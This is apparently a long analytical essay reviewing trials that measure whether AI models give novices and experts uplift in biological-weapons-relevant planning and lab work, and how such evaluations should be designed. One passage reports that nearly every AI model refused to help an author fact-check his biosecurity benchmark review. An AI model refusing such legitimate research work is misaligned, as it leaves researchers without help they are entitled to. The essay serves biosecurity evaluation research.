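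The earliest study listed in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) is a 2023 classroom exercise in which about three groups questioned chatbots. The chatbots gave relevant information, but no group worked without them, so the exercise couldn't show how much they had added.

In a RAND red-team study that Mouton, Lucas and Guest published in January 2024, fifteen small teams posed as hostile groups and planned a biological attack. Some teams had an AI model and the internet, while a comparison group had the internet alone. Each member could spend up to 80 hours on the plan over seven weeks. Experts then graded how likely the plans were to work and found major flaws in them, with or without AI.

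The average grades of the two sets of plans did not differ significantly (P = 0.64). If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 64 percent of the time. One of the two models in the study seemed to raise the grades slightly and the other to lower them. But with fifteen teams, the study could have detected only a large effect. The teams also used public versions of the models, which refused some of their questions, so the results partly reflect those refusals.

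OpenAI published a larger study the same month, with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students who had taken some biology. Half of each group could use GPT-4, and OpenAI gave the experts a research version that didn't refuse dangerous questions. Graders marked the written answers out of ten. With GPT-4, the experts' accuracy rose by an average of 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. Completeness rose by 0.82 and 0.41 respectively. None of these gains was statistically significant. The practical effect of a 0.88-point gain is also unclear, because nobody knows how much more likely a plan is to succeed if it scores six instead of five.

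Anthropic's similar 2024 trial for Claude 3, with 30 experts in three groups, also found no significant uplift. All three studies suggest that the models of 2023 and early 2024 did not greatly help with planning. None could rule out a modest effect, and none tested whether participants could carry out their plans.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The largest trial of hands-on work took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Active Site, a research nonprofit, gave beginners a stocked laboratory and very little explanation. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the design and results.

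The researchers recruited 153 people, none with more than two weeks of practical experience in the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half studied biology or a related field. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to a group with AI and the internet and 76 to a group with the internet alone. The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions. The internet group could watch videos and read forums but couldn't post questions, and the researchers blocked AI tools on its devices.

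Each participant worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five harmless tasks: measuring liquids accurately, keeping human cells alive, assembling DNA, producing a virus that can't reproduce by itself, and measuring genetic material. Participants were told the goal of each task but not how to reach it, and had to work out which supplies and equipment to use. They could try as often as they liked. The judges did not know which group a sample came from.

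The researchers had announced in advance that their main measure would be the share of people who completed all three middle tasks, the core of the work. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The success rate with AI was about four-fifths of the rate without it (a risk ratio of 0.79).

Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead, so the result doesn't show that AI made people worse. The 95 percent interval for the risk ratio, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If 6.6 percent of beginners succeed with the internet alone, that means anywhere from under 2 percent to about 17 percent could succeed with AI. The main result is therefore evidence against a very large effect, but it is compatible with a moderate benefit, no effect, or some harm.

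Hong and colleagues had expected many more people to finish. They calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling.

### Where the AI group did better

The individual tasks are more informative because more people completed them.

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
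| Measuring liquids | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the harmless virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material | 10% | 7% |

The AI group led on four of the five tasks. The clearest difference was in cell culture, where 68.8 percent succeeded with AI and 55.3 percent without it. A lead at least that large would appear by chance about 6 percent of the time (P = 0.059), just above the usual 5 percent cutoff. The people with AI also succeeded about six days sooner and with fewer attempts.

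Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 79.7 percent of those with AI succeeded at cell culture, compared with 62.5 percent of those without it, a statistically significant difference. This evidence is slightly weaker than it looks, because AI may have affected who gave up, and leaving those people out can distort the comparison. Researchers who make many comparisons will also sometimes find a significant one by chance.

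Few people finished the tasks, so the researchers combined the evidence from all five in a single statistical model. They estimated that AI would make success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 10 percent of beginners would complete such a task with the internet, the best guess is that about 14 percent would do so with AI, with a plausible range of 7 to 26 percent. The estimated probability that AI helps at all was about 86 percent. This is the trial's best single estimate of uplift, but the researchers chose the method after seeing how few people had finished, and it assumes that results on one task are informative about the others.

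The AI group also got further through the tasks it didn't finish. Hong and colleagues split the last four tasks into steps and found that a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of the 22 steps. (Active Site's own summary says 16 of 17, apparently using a different division.) The steps aren't independent evidence, because anyone who reaches the sixth step of a task has also completed the first five. If a few more people in one group make a good start, that group will lead at every later step. Under a model that allows for this, the probability that AI helped people progress was between 81 and 96 percent, depending on the task.

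The results also suggest that a few people were much better at laboratory work than the rest. In the internet group, 18 percent managed to assemble the DNA and 12 percent to produce the virus. If these abilities had been unrelated, fewer than two people would have managed both, but at least five did, since five completed the whole core sequence. The concern is the most capable beginner in a large population, and the trial's averages may be a poor guide to what that person could do.

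### How people used the models

All participants had four hours of training in using AI before the trial began. Those with AI sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40 percent of them never uploaded a picture. Heavy users did no better at cell culture than light users, and people who uploaded more pictures did no better than those who uploaded fewer, so it is unclear whether more practice at using AI would have helped.

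Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, above any single AI model. This fits the idea that people learn physical skills better from a demonstration than from text. During the trial, the AI users became somewhat less confident in AI, while the group without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them.

Participants in the trial didn't have to find a laboratory, obtain supplies, hide their work or join the separate tasks into one continuous project, all of which would make a real project harder. But an attacker could also spend longer than eight weeks and might be more determined than a student earning an hourly wage, which would make success more likely. These differences apply to both groups, so they matter more for the success rates than for the comparison between the groups.

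### What the experts had predicted

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict the trial's main result before it was known. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) compares their predictions with what happened. The table gives each group's median forecast and the figures the trial's researchers had used to plan it.

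| Who predicted | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| The trial's planners | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The 30 biosecurity experts in the sample made predictions that fell between those of the other two groups. Nearly everyone overestimated how well beginners would do, and most expected AI to help much more than it did.

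The virologists' forecasts were the furthest off, although they knew the work best. They expected nearly a third of beginners to succeed using only the internet. They mainly underestimated how hard the work is for a beginner, and may have forgotten how much they once had to learn, like the Russian weapons scientist who said the work was easy until he had to describe it. But they expected AI to raise the success rate by only a third, which is about what the statistical model later estimated for the core tasks (1.32 times, with a wide interval). The groups of forecasters were small, so the differences between them are uncertain.

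More than half of the internet group succeeded at cell culture within eight weeks. Hong and colleagues had expected it to be difficult without a teacher because it depends on tacit knowledge, such as how to keep things sterile and judge by eye whether cells are healthy. The result is evidence against the broadest version of the view that skill was the barrier, which holds that beginners can't acquire any such skill alone. The narrower version still fits the results, because the same people mostly failed at the next two tasks.

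After learning the results, the forecasters predicted that 7 percent of an AI group would succeed if somebody repeated the trial with newer models in 2026, and 11 percent in 2030. One of the trial's co-authors calls the result a "snapshot" of mid-2025 in a commentary published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. Four new frontier models came out during the trial.

### Bad advice and unskilled hands

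In this trial, Rodriguez and colleagues, from SecureBio and RAND, found frequent errors in the models' advice. They also used the laboratory notebooks from one task to work out how many beginners had failed at the bench and how many had followed a plan that couldn't work. They published their findings in November 2026.

Of the 77 people in the AI group, 60 began the task and only 12 succeeded. The notebooks show that only 29 of the 60 had a plan that could have worked by their last attempt. The other 31 would have failed however skilful they were. The original analysis had counted 56 of the 60 as having made the right preparations, which made it look as though nearly all the failures had happened in the lab work.

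Bad plans therefore account for more of the failures than previously recognised, but 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed. The success rate among those 29 was 41 percent, compared with 21 percent using the original count of 56.

If good advice had given all 60 a workable plan and 41 percent of them had succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes, or 32 percent of the whole AI group, compared with 18 percent of the internet group. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who found a workable plan despite the models' mistakes may also have been better at everything else. Rodriguez and colleagues say only that the success rate "could be as high as" 41 percent, and that nobody can know whether the others would have failed in the lab anyway.

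The counts also cover only people who had AI, so they don't show whether that group planned better or worse than people who had only the internet.

### Two smaller bench trials

The US government's Los Alamos National Laboratory ran a pilot with ten employees who had never worked in a wet lab. Five could use the internet and OpenAI's o1, a model from late 2024, and five could use only the internet. Romero-Severson and colleagues asked both groups to carry out a common three-day procedure with harmless bacteria.

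Three of the five people with AI succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. With groups this small, chance alone would produce a lead at least as large about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, four of the five with AI had succeeded. The paper reports three of five for the comparison group, but it describes only two successes, one at the first attempt and one later.

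The staff also helped participants who got stuck, which makes the final success rates hard to interpret. Romero-Severson and colleagues don't claim to have measured an effect, and they think watching how people use AI can be more useful than testing for statistical significance. They noticed, for instance, that an earlier version of ChatGPT repeatedly gave instructions to press a red button on machines that had none. The later model mostly avoided this, but reading its long answers slowed people down.

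Anthropic also ran a wet-lab trial with eight people and found no evidence of uplift, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. A trial that small could have detected only a very large effect, so it adds little to the result from Cambridge.

The UK AI Security Institute may have the most important unpublished evidence. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, the institute wrote in a December 2025 report that in its internal studies "novices can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" when they have help. This doesn't contradict the Cambridge trial, where some novices also succeeded, including several without AI. We can't tell whether the institute found uplift at the bench without knowing how many novices succeeded with AI and how many succeeded without it.

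### Larger gains at a desk

Trials limited to computer-based tasks have found much larger effects with models from 2025. In the largest, researchers from SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing models, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 percent interval, 2.63 to 6.87).

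The 4.16 figure is an odds ratio, which makes the gain sound slightly bigger than it was. A person who answers 5 percent of questions correctly has odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives a success rate of about 18 percent, which is 3.6 times as high. Zhang and colleagues report that, after statistical adjustment, accuracy rose from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. This is a large effect, but the novices still answered more than four out of five questions incorrectly.

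Ten of the participants had backgrounds in subjects such as English, philosophy and political science. Over two months, they worked through written questions, some with AI and some without. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. They typically did one long task each, which could take up to 13 hours. Participants could consult several models and compare their answers.

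On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 27.7 percent with AI and 5.1 percent without, while expert virologists scored 22.2 percent. Novices with AI outscored the experts on three of the four tests where a comparison was possible. But the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so the result doesn't show that the novices were better virologists. On most of the tests, the best model working alone scored higher than novices using models, so the novices often made the results worse by rejecting a right answer or asking the wrong question.

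The exception was a long virology exercise, in which people with AI scored 53.4 percent and people without it 58.2 percent, which is no real difference. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper at the start. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed the need to search for information, which is where AI would have helped most. If they are right, a model's advantage over the internet may lie largely in finding and selecting what is already written down, which would be less worrying than an ability to teach judgement. This is only weak evidence, though, because some models refused to help with the task and the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions.

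Refusals seem to have mattered little elsewhere in the study. The models had their ordinary safeguards, but 89.6 percent of participants with AI gave no indication of difficulty with them. This evidence is limited, because people who met a refusal may not have mentioned it.

The UK AI Security Institute found a gain of similar size in written planning. Transformer reports that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely as those with the internet to write a feasible plan for a demanding virology experiment. The institute tested such plans in a laboratory, but the non-experts did not have to carry out the plans they wrote.

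The results of Anthropic's planning trials also depended on the model. In 2025, novices scored 2.53 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as with the internet alone, and 1.70 times as high with the weaker Sonnet 4. The Opus 4 result contributed to Anthropic's decision to release that model under stricter safeguards. Zhang and colleagues point out that earlier trials of this kind had as few as eight to ten participants, so the exact multiples don't mean much.

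The newest trial is harder to interpret. In November 2026, the AI company Reflection reported on a trial in which 20 people without scientific training had five hours to write a plan for a hazardous biological project. Ten used Reflection's model, Beam, and ten used Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Seventeen of the 20 scored zero. The average score was 0.4 for Beam users and 6.6 for Kimi K3 users, but one Kimi K3 user scored 56, about 85 percent of that group's total.

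The *Beam Model Technical Report* concludes that neither model offers novices material uplift, but its trial can't show that because it had no group with only the internet. It compared the two models with each other, and the results would look the same whether both helped or neither did. Given the many scores of zero, most untrained people probably can't produce a good plan in an afternoon, even with a model from 2026. One participant scored 56, so an occasional person may get much further, but a single case can't show how much of that was due to the model.

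### Trials with experts

If experts get better answers from AI than beginners do, they may gain more from it. There was some sign of this in OpenAI's 2024 study, where experts gained more than students. Later trials by Anthropic found clearer gains. With Claude Opus 4.5, people with doctorates scored 1.97 times as high on a virology planning task as those with only the internet.

Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes further trials with biologists at that level. On a planning task, those with AI averaged 0.64 out of 1, against 0.37 for those with the internet, a statistically significant difference. Still, the graders did not consider even the best plan fully viable.

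Expertise doesn't always protect people from a model's mistakes. In a small 2025 study by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, people with graduate training in biology tried to predict the consequences of a threat they hadn't studied. Those with AI did slightly worse than those without, partly because false statements from the models misled them. The difference was not statistically significant, but the study shows that expertise in one part of biology may not help much in another.

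The end product in all these trials was a document. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a trial that measures how much AI helps experienced biologists with lab work. The co-author writing for METR explains that such trials are hard to run because experts are harder to recruit than students, and success is harder to define when people are designing something new instead of repeating an established procedure. Research with both peaceful and harmful uses also needs closer supervision.

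### The results together

| Study | Participants | Setting | Models from | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 15 teams | Planning | 2023 | No significant difference |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 experts, 50 students | Written answers | 2023 | Gains of 0.25 to 0.88 points out of 10, not significant |
| Anthropic, 2024 | 30 experts | Planning | Early 2024 | No significant uplift |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 novices | Bench | Late 2024 | 3 of 5 with AI, 1 of 5 without, at first attempt |
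| Anthropic, 2025 | 8 people | Bench | 2025 or earlier | No evidence of uplift |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Small groups of novices | Planning | Mid-2025 | Scores 2.53 times as high (Opus 4), 1.70 times (Sonnet 4) |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Bench, eight weeks | Mid-2025 | Core tasks 5.2% with AI, 6.6% without; typical task 1.42 times as likely (0.74 to 2.62) |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Computer | Mid-2025 | About 17% correct with AI, 5% without |
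| Esvelt, 2025 | Biologists outside their field | Written predictions | 2025 or earlier | Slightly worse with AI, not significant |
| UK AI Security Institute | Non-experts | Planning, with laboratory checks | 2025 or earlier | Feasible plan almost 5 times as likely |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.5 | People with doctorates | Planning | Late 2025 | Scores 1.97 times as high |
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview | Biologists with doctorates | Planning | 2026 | 0.64 with AI, 0.37 without |
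| *Beam Model Technical Report* | 20 novices | Planning | 2026 | 17 of 20 scored zero; no internet-only group |

With models from 2025 onwards, AI improved performance greatly on written tasks, but its gains in laboratory work were small or uncertain. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a University of Virginia essay on the Hong and Zhang trials, concludes that the knowledge barriers to dangerous biology are falling faster than the physical ones.

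That is probably right, but the contrast is less sharp than the figures of 4.16 and 0.79 suggest. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against directly comparing estimates from studies that range from written tests to wet-lab work. Part of the problem is that the two trials used different measures. Converting Zhang's odds into success rates, starting from 5 percent, shows that AI made a correct answer about 3.6 times as likely, with a range from roughly 2.4 to 5.3. The pooled wet-lab estimate is 1.42, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Zhang's figure is higher, but the ranges slightly overlap, and the trials differed in tasks and participants as well as setting.

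Planning and lab work are also less separate than the table makes them look. About half of the people who began the task that Rodriguez and colleagues studied failed at the planning stage, before their manual skill could matter. Better models should reduce such failures, and the planning trials suggest that models have improved quickly since 2023. How much this would raise success in the lab depends on how many people with a good plan still can't carry it out, which was 17 of 29 in the only large trial.

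Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the Cambridge trial with newer models, so there is no trend in laboratory results to compare with the trend on written tasks. Reflection says its wet-lab trials are at an early stage. The best evidence so far about hands-on work covers beginners, not trained biologists, and models that are more than a year old.

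## What the history implies for the design of evaluations

Forecasters in the 2000s watched information spread and assumed that ability would follow. People who test AI models could repeat the mistake by measuring the information a model can provide and assuming that its users can act on it. In late 2024, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* found that studies of AI-related biological risk were few, often speculative and limited in their methods. Better studies now exist, and the explanations for the failed forecasts suggest what future ones should measure.

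### What to test

If lack of skill was the barrier, researchers have to test how well people do laboratory work as well as what models know. The large gains that Zhang and colleagues found on computer tasks did not appear in laboratory work, so one kind of test can't replace the other. Testing people on the dangerous work would be irresponsible, so researchers use harmless tasks that need similar skills. After their pilot, Romero-Severson and colleagues listed what such a task needs. Above all, it must stay safe even if a beginner gets everything wrong. Few people should be able to complete it without AI. It should also resemble what an attacker with specified aims and resources would have to do, have separate parts, and be scored without relying on an observer's opinion.

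Knowledge tests are still useful, but less so than they were. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* argues that a low score can help rule out a danger. If testers try hard to draw a piece of knowledge out of a model and fail, the model probably can't teach it to anyone. High scores are harder to interpret because they describe only the model's answers, and the risk also depends on who asks, what they can do with the answers, and whether they want to hurt anyone. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) reviews what biosecurity evaluations measure and how far those measurements are from an estimate of real-world risk.

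Many benchmarks are becoming less useful even as measures of knowledge. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used a method from educational testing that estimates how well each question separates strong candidates from weak ones, and found that many of the tasks were no longer informative. Recent progress was concentrated in the difficult tasks thought to matter most for real-world risk, and an average over the whole benchmark could easily hide it.

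If organisation was the barrier, evaluations need long projects in which people or models must plan, notice problems and recover from them. The Cambridge trial lasted eight weeks, but it supplied the laboratory and divided the work into separate tasks that participants didn't have to combine. It therefore left out much of what defeated Aum. Many shorter studies leave out more, and it can be hard to tell how much. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), one researcher complains that companies often don't report whether participants had a day or a week.

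Some newer tests of models on their own come closer to this. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026), in *LabBench*, took 20 decisions from the records of real laboratories, gave AI agents everything the scientists had known at the time, and asked what to do next. The best two agents, from OpenAI and Anthropic, met about 41 percent of the grading criteria. They interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although a one-sentence hint showed that they had the relevant knowledge. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 routine tasks because ordinary laboratory work is full of failed experiments and ambiguous images, which benchmarks built from the tidy figures in published papers may miss. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) reports that Sequitur Research used a simulated laboratory with harmless organisms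 to measure how much of a workflow OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra can carry out alone.

If hardly anyone wanted to carry out an attack, testing whether people can do the task can't predict attacks. Everyone in such a trial has agreed to attempt the task, so the trial measures what happens once somebody tries, not how many people would try or whether they would prefer a gun. Participants also differ from attackers in how long they persist. Researchers can pay participants to keep going, but Romero-Severson and colleagues warn that the money may also change who volunteers.

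If the warnings were early rather than wrong, the trend matters more than any single result. To measure it, researchers would have to give the same tasks to similar people at regular intervals. They have repeated written benchmarks with models for years, but apparently have not yet done the same with beginners doing lab work.

### Compared with what

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) define harmful uplift as the increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow. Uplift is therefore always a difference between two groups, and the choice of comparison group determines what a trial measures.

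Giving the second group only the internet is especially important here because people once expected the internet to be enough. Nobody tested that expectation at the time. The internet group in Cambridge came close to testing it 25 years later. It had the open web, a stocked laboratory and eight weeks, and five of its 76 members completed the core tasks. Without this group, readers could also overestimate the effect of AI, because 69 percent of the beginners with AI learned to keep human cells alive, but so did 55 percent of those with only the internet.

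Keeping such a group from using AI is hard. A patient who gets the placebo in a drug trial can't easily obtain the drug, as one researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues pointed out, but anyone can open a chatbot at home. Hong and colleagues lent participants restricted laptops and blocked even the AI summaries in search results. In the exit survey, four of the 76 admitted to using AI occasionally, and excluding them did not change the conclusions. Other researchers suggest an amnesty at the end of a trial, so that participants can admit to using AI without losing their pay.

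The internet group also couldn't post questions or send email, which made its members more isolated than most people with internet access. This restriction could make AI look more useful than it is, because a patient stranger on a forum can do some of what a model does.

Internet access without AI is becoming a less realistic baseline every year. *Cyborg evals*, an essay on software engineering, cites a METR survey in which 30 to 50 percent of developers said they had withheld some tasks from a study because they didn't want to do them without AI. It proposes comparing people who have a new model with people who have the current one, a design that *we need to get serious about uplift studies* also discusses. This comparison suits a company deciding whether to release its next model, since the public already has the current one.

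But small improvements can compound. Suppose each of eight successive models made beginners 20 percent more likely to succeed than the model before it. A trial of any one step would probably find no significant effect, yet beginners using the eighth model would be 4.3 times as likely to succeed as they were at the start (1.2⁸ ≈ 4.3). One of Paskov's interviewees called this the "boiling frog" problem. It gives evaluators a good reason to keep a group without AI for as long as anyone will join it, even if most people no longer work that way.

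A third possibility is to give some participants an experienced human mentor. This would show how much of a mentor's benefit a model provides, and whether the trial can detect help at all. If beginners with a mentor did no better than beginners with the internet, the trial was probably too short, too small or too difficult to detect any kind of help, and a finding of no uplift from AI would be weak evidence that AI doesn't help. SecureBio warns that people may take a result to mean there is no risk when the trial's design could not have detected it.

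### Beginners or biologists

The main argument for testing beginners is that there are so many of them. Suppose one person in a million would start an epidemic if they could. That would be 250 people among 250 million adults without training, and an average of 0.25 among 250,000 trained biologists. A biologist would have to be a thousand times as likely to succeed as an untrained adult for the two groups to be equally dangerous.

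That can't happen on tasks like those in Cambridge. About 6 percent of the beginners completed the core sequence, so even a biologist who never failed would be only about 16 times as likely to succeed. It could easily happen on work that almost no beginner completes. The argument from numbers is therefore strong for simpler attacks and much weaker for the most ambitious ones.

Beginners are also easier to study. Researchers can recruit dozens of them with one rule, such as no more than two weeks of laboratory experience, and random assignment will then produce two similar groups.

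Trained people need less help than novices and may already have a laboratory, as the suspect in the 2001 anthrax letters did. Some critics of the Cambridge trial argue that novice uplift is the wrong measure for the largest risks. Someone with partial expertise may lack only one or two things, knows what to ask, and notices when an answer is wrong, so they should benefit from a better model well before a complete beginner does. A company that waited for beginners to succeed before strengthening its safeguards would be acting on a late sign of danger.

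Defenders of novice trials can answer that experts may gain little because they already have much of the knowledge a model could provide. Ordinary research offers some evidence for this. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT which found that researchers use AI a great deal but that it helps them less in the laboratory. The history is also somewhat reassuring about motive, since the number of trained biologists has grown for decades without a matching rise in attacks. But neither point shows that the critics are wrong about who would benefit first. A modest gain for a few capable people could matter more for the worst outcomes than a large gain for beginners who still fail.

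The two sides are partly worried about different attacks, and at least one developer now treats them separately. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 uses one threshold for models that could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and a higher one for models that could replace the rare experts needed to make a new weapon. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that the model had passed the lower threshold but not the higher. A trial of beginners is relevant to the lower threshold but provides almost no evidence about the higher. Even for the lower threshold, the best participants might be people with a science degree and some laboratory experience, who fall between the groups that most trials recruit.

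A trial could include people with several levels of training. In cybersecurity, RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* did so with 157 participants in different skill tiers. Experts also differ so much from one another that a few unusually good ones could decide the result. One solution is to compare each expert's performance on one task with AI and on an equally hard task without it, with half the experts using AI first and half using it second. This design needs fewer people, but the two tasks have to be truly equal in difficulty, and experts who use AI first still have what they learned from it when they do the second task.

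### What 76 people in a group can detect

**Statistical power** is the chance that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. It depends on how many people take part and how many of them succeed.

Hong and colleagues planned for 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group to complete the core tasks. With about 75 people in each group, the study would have had 90 percent power to detect that difference. Instead, about 6 percent succeeded in each group. Five of the 76 people who had only the internet succeeded, so 13 of the 77 people in the AI group (17 percent) would have had to succeed for the difference to pass the usual test of significance. That is more than two and a half times the internet group's rate.

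Even a true rise from 6.6 to about 12 percent, which roughly doubles the odds, would probably have gone undetected. By a standard approximation, researchers would need about 250 people per group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6 percent. With the 18.8 percent Hong and colleagues had expected, groups of 76 would have been roughly enough.

A trial's task can also be too easy. Romero-Severson and colleagues found that people without AI could mostly complete their task, though help from the staff had made the result less clear. In Cambridge, 55 percent of the internet group succeeded at cell culture, so AI could not have doubled the success rate. Romero-Severson and colleagues want tasks that almost nobody in the comparison group can complete. Such tasks work well if AI helps a lot, but if it helps only a little, nearly everyone in both groups fails and the researchers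 learn almost nothing. Hong and colleagues recommend larger pilot studies to find the right difficulty, or longer trials so that more people have time to finish.

Romero-Severson and colleagues would rather drop formal significance tests because they think people vary too much in aptitude and motivation. They want researchers to record in detail how participants use AI and where they go wrong. Such records have proved valuable. Rodriguez and colleagues discovered from notebooks and transcripts how often bad advice had ruined the beginners' plans. But description alone can't show whether the same people would have done as well without AI, and the results influence decisions about releasing models. The notebooks were so informative partly because they came from a large randomised trial.

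### Partial progress

Researchers can learn more from a small trial by recording how far people get as well as whether they finish. If five people in each group complete a project but 40 with AI and 20 without it get halfway, researchers who count only completions will miss the difference.

Hong and colleagues chose one of these milestones for each task in advance, but placed most of them rather late, so they couldn't separate people who had made good early progress from people who had hardly begun. The researchers later divided the tasks into finer steps, which was more informative, but they did this after seeing how few people finished. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest making the parts of a task independent, so that someone who fails one part can still attempt the next. Every participant then provides evidence about every part, but nobody has to deal with the consequences of an earlier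 mistake, as they would in a real project.

A milestone can also measure the wrong thing. In one Cambridge task, the original count of workable plans was nearly double the correct number because it included everyone who had asked for the right materials. Many of them had asked for several sets and then used a wrong one.

Reaching even a well-chosen milestone doesn't show that people would have completed the whole process. If the hardest step comes last, AI could help many more people reach that step without increasing the number who complete it. Whether that matters depends on how many attempts people get and whether the next model helps with the last step.

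### Out of date on publication

Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026. In December 2025, Romero-Severson and colleagues published a study of a model from late 2024. In its February 2026 commentary on the Cambridge trial, METR treats these delays as a basic mismatch. A careful trial takes many weeks to run and much longer to prepare, while companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release.

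People who could run the trial were scarcer than money. It took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for another well-known biology benchmark. Most of the costs are fixed, so testing an additional model adds little once the participants are in place. METR's commentary proposes large trials about twice a year, with benchmarks covering the models released in between. SecureBio thinks once a year is more realistic.

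This plan assumes that a company can tighten its safeguards if a trial later finds a problem, which is true only if the model runs on the company's own computers. Anyone can download and keep an open-weight model, so the evidence has to come before it is released.

SecureBio proposes connecting the trials with the benchmarks by looking for "correlates of uplift", which are analogous to the blood tests that doctors use to judge whether a vaccine has worked. If a model's bad advice caused participants to fail, testers can ask newer models about the same problem, which is much cheaper than another trial. Rodriguez and colleagues did something similar and found that 2026 models no longer made several of the old mistakes. The method is promising, but there has been only one large bench trial, and one trial can't establish how closely better answers correspond to better laboratory work.

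If a trial finds that a model helps beginners a great deal, that model's successors probably will too, as a reader of SecureBio's post observed. A finding of little or no uplift is much less likely to hold for later models.

Trials may underestimate later uplift, because users' skills and tools can improve after a trial ends. One of Paskov's interviewees expected that a person who had never used AI would gain little from it at first, but might succeed at the same task after six months of practice. METR's commentary adds that a trial measures a model's ability and its users' skill together, and that outsiders may need months to build tools that make a model more useful. In Cambridge, however, previous experience with AI made no clear difference.

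The model can even change during a trial. A researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a public model had begun refusing more requests after an unannounced update. Participants in the first and last months of a long study might then be using effectively different products under the same name. Companies could prevent this by guaranteeing researchers a fixed version.

### Deciding in advance

Hong and colleagues publicly registered their main measure before the trial began, and their analysis plan before they knew who had been in which group. This stopped them from choosing a more flattering measure afterwards. Similarly, because forecasts were collected beforehand, nobody could claim to have expected the result all along, and according to METR's commentary several people lowered their estimates of the risk.

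None of this commits the people who use the results to any particular response. Suppose a company had promised stricter safeguards if AI at least doubled beginners' success at a typical laboratory task. The Cambridge estimate was 1.42, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62, which neither shows a doubling nor rules one out, so the company could call the result reassuring while a critic called it alarming. A useful commitment would also cover inconclusive results, which are the most likely outcome when trials are small. METR adds in its commentary that safeguards take months to build, so companies should have them ready before a trial shows they are needed.

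SecureBio argues that wrongly dismissing a real danger does far more harm than a false alarm, which suggests treating doubtful results as a reason for caution. This would also remove the incentive for a company that wants to release a model to run a trial too small to find anything. But caution can hinder legitimate work. When Turner asked AI agents to check the facts in his review of biosecurity benchmarks, he got refusals from nearly every model he tried and ended up doing the checking himself. A company therefore needs to decide before a trial how large an effect it would accept missing, which also determines how many people the researchers have to recruit.

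## How to read an uplift result

An uplift figure describes how people did on a task that researchers gave them. Uplift trials don't measure how many people attempt an attack, or what happens to them before and after the part of the work that AI helps with. Both are needed to estimate risk, meaning how often an attack is likely to happen.

### From a ratio to a number of attacks

Written as a product, the risk chain is:

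expected attacks = attempts × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

"Attempts" is the number of serious attempts in some period. Each p is the chance of getting through one link for someone who has got through all the earlier ones. "Expected" means the long-run average, so 0.1 expected attacks a decade is about one a century.

Suppose that 100 people make a serious attempt each decade, and that each has a 0.1 percent chance of success. All the numbers in this table are invented.

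| Scenario | Attempts per decade | Success per attempt | Expected attacks | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 100 | 0.1% | 0.1 | 10% |
| AI makes success five times as likely | 100 | 0.5% | 0.5 | 39% |
| AI also doubles the attempts | 200 | 0.5% | 1 | 63% |

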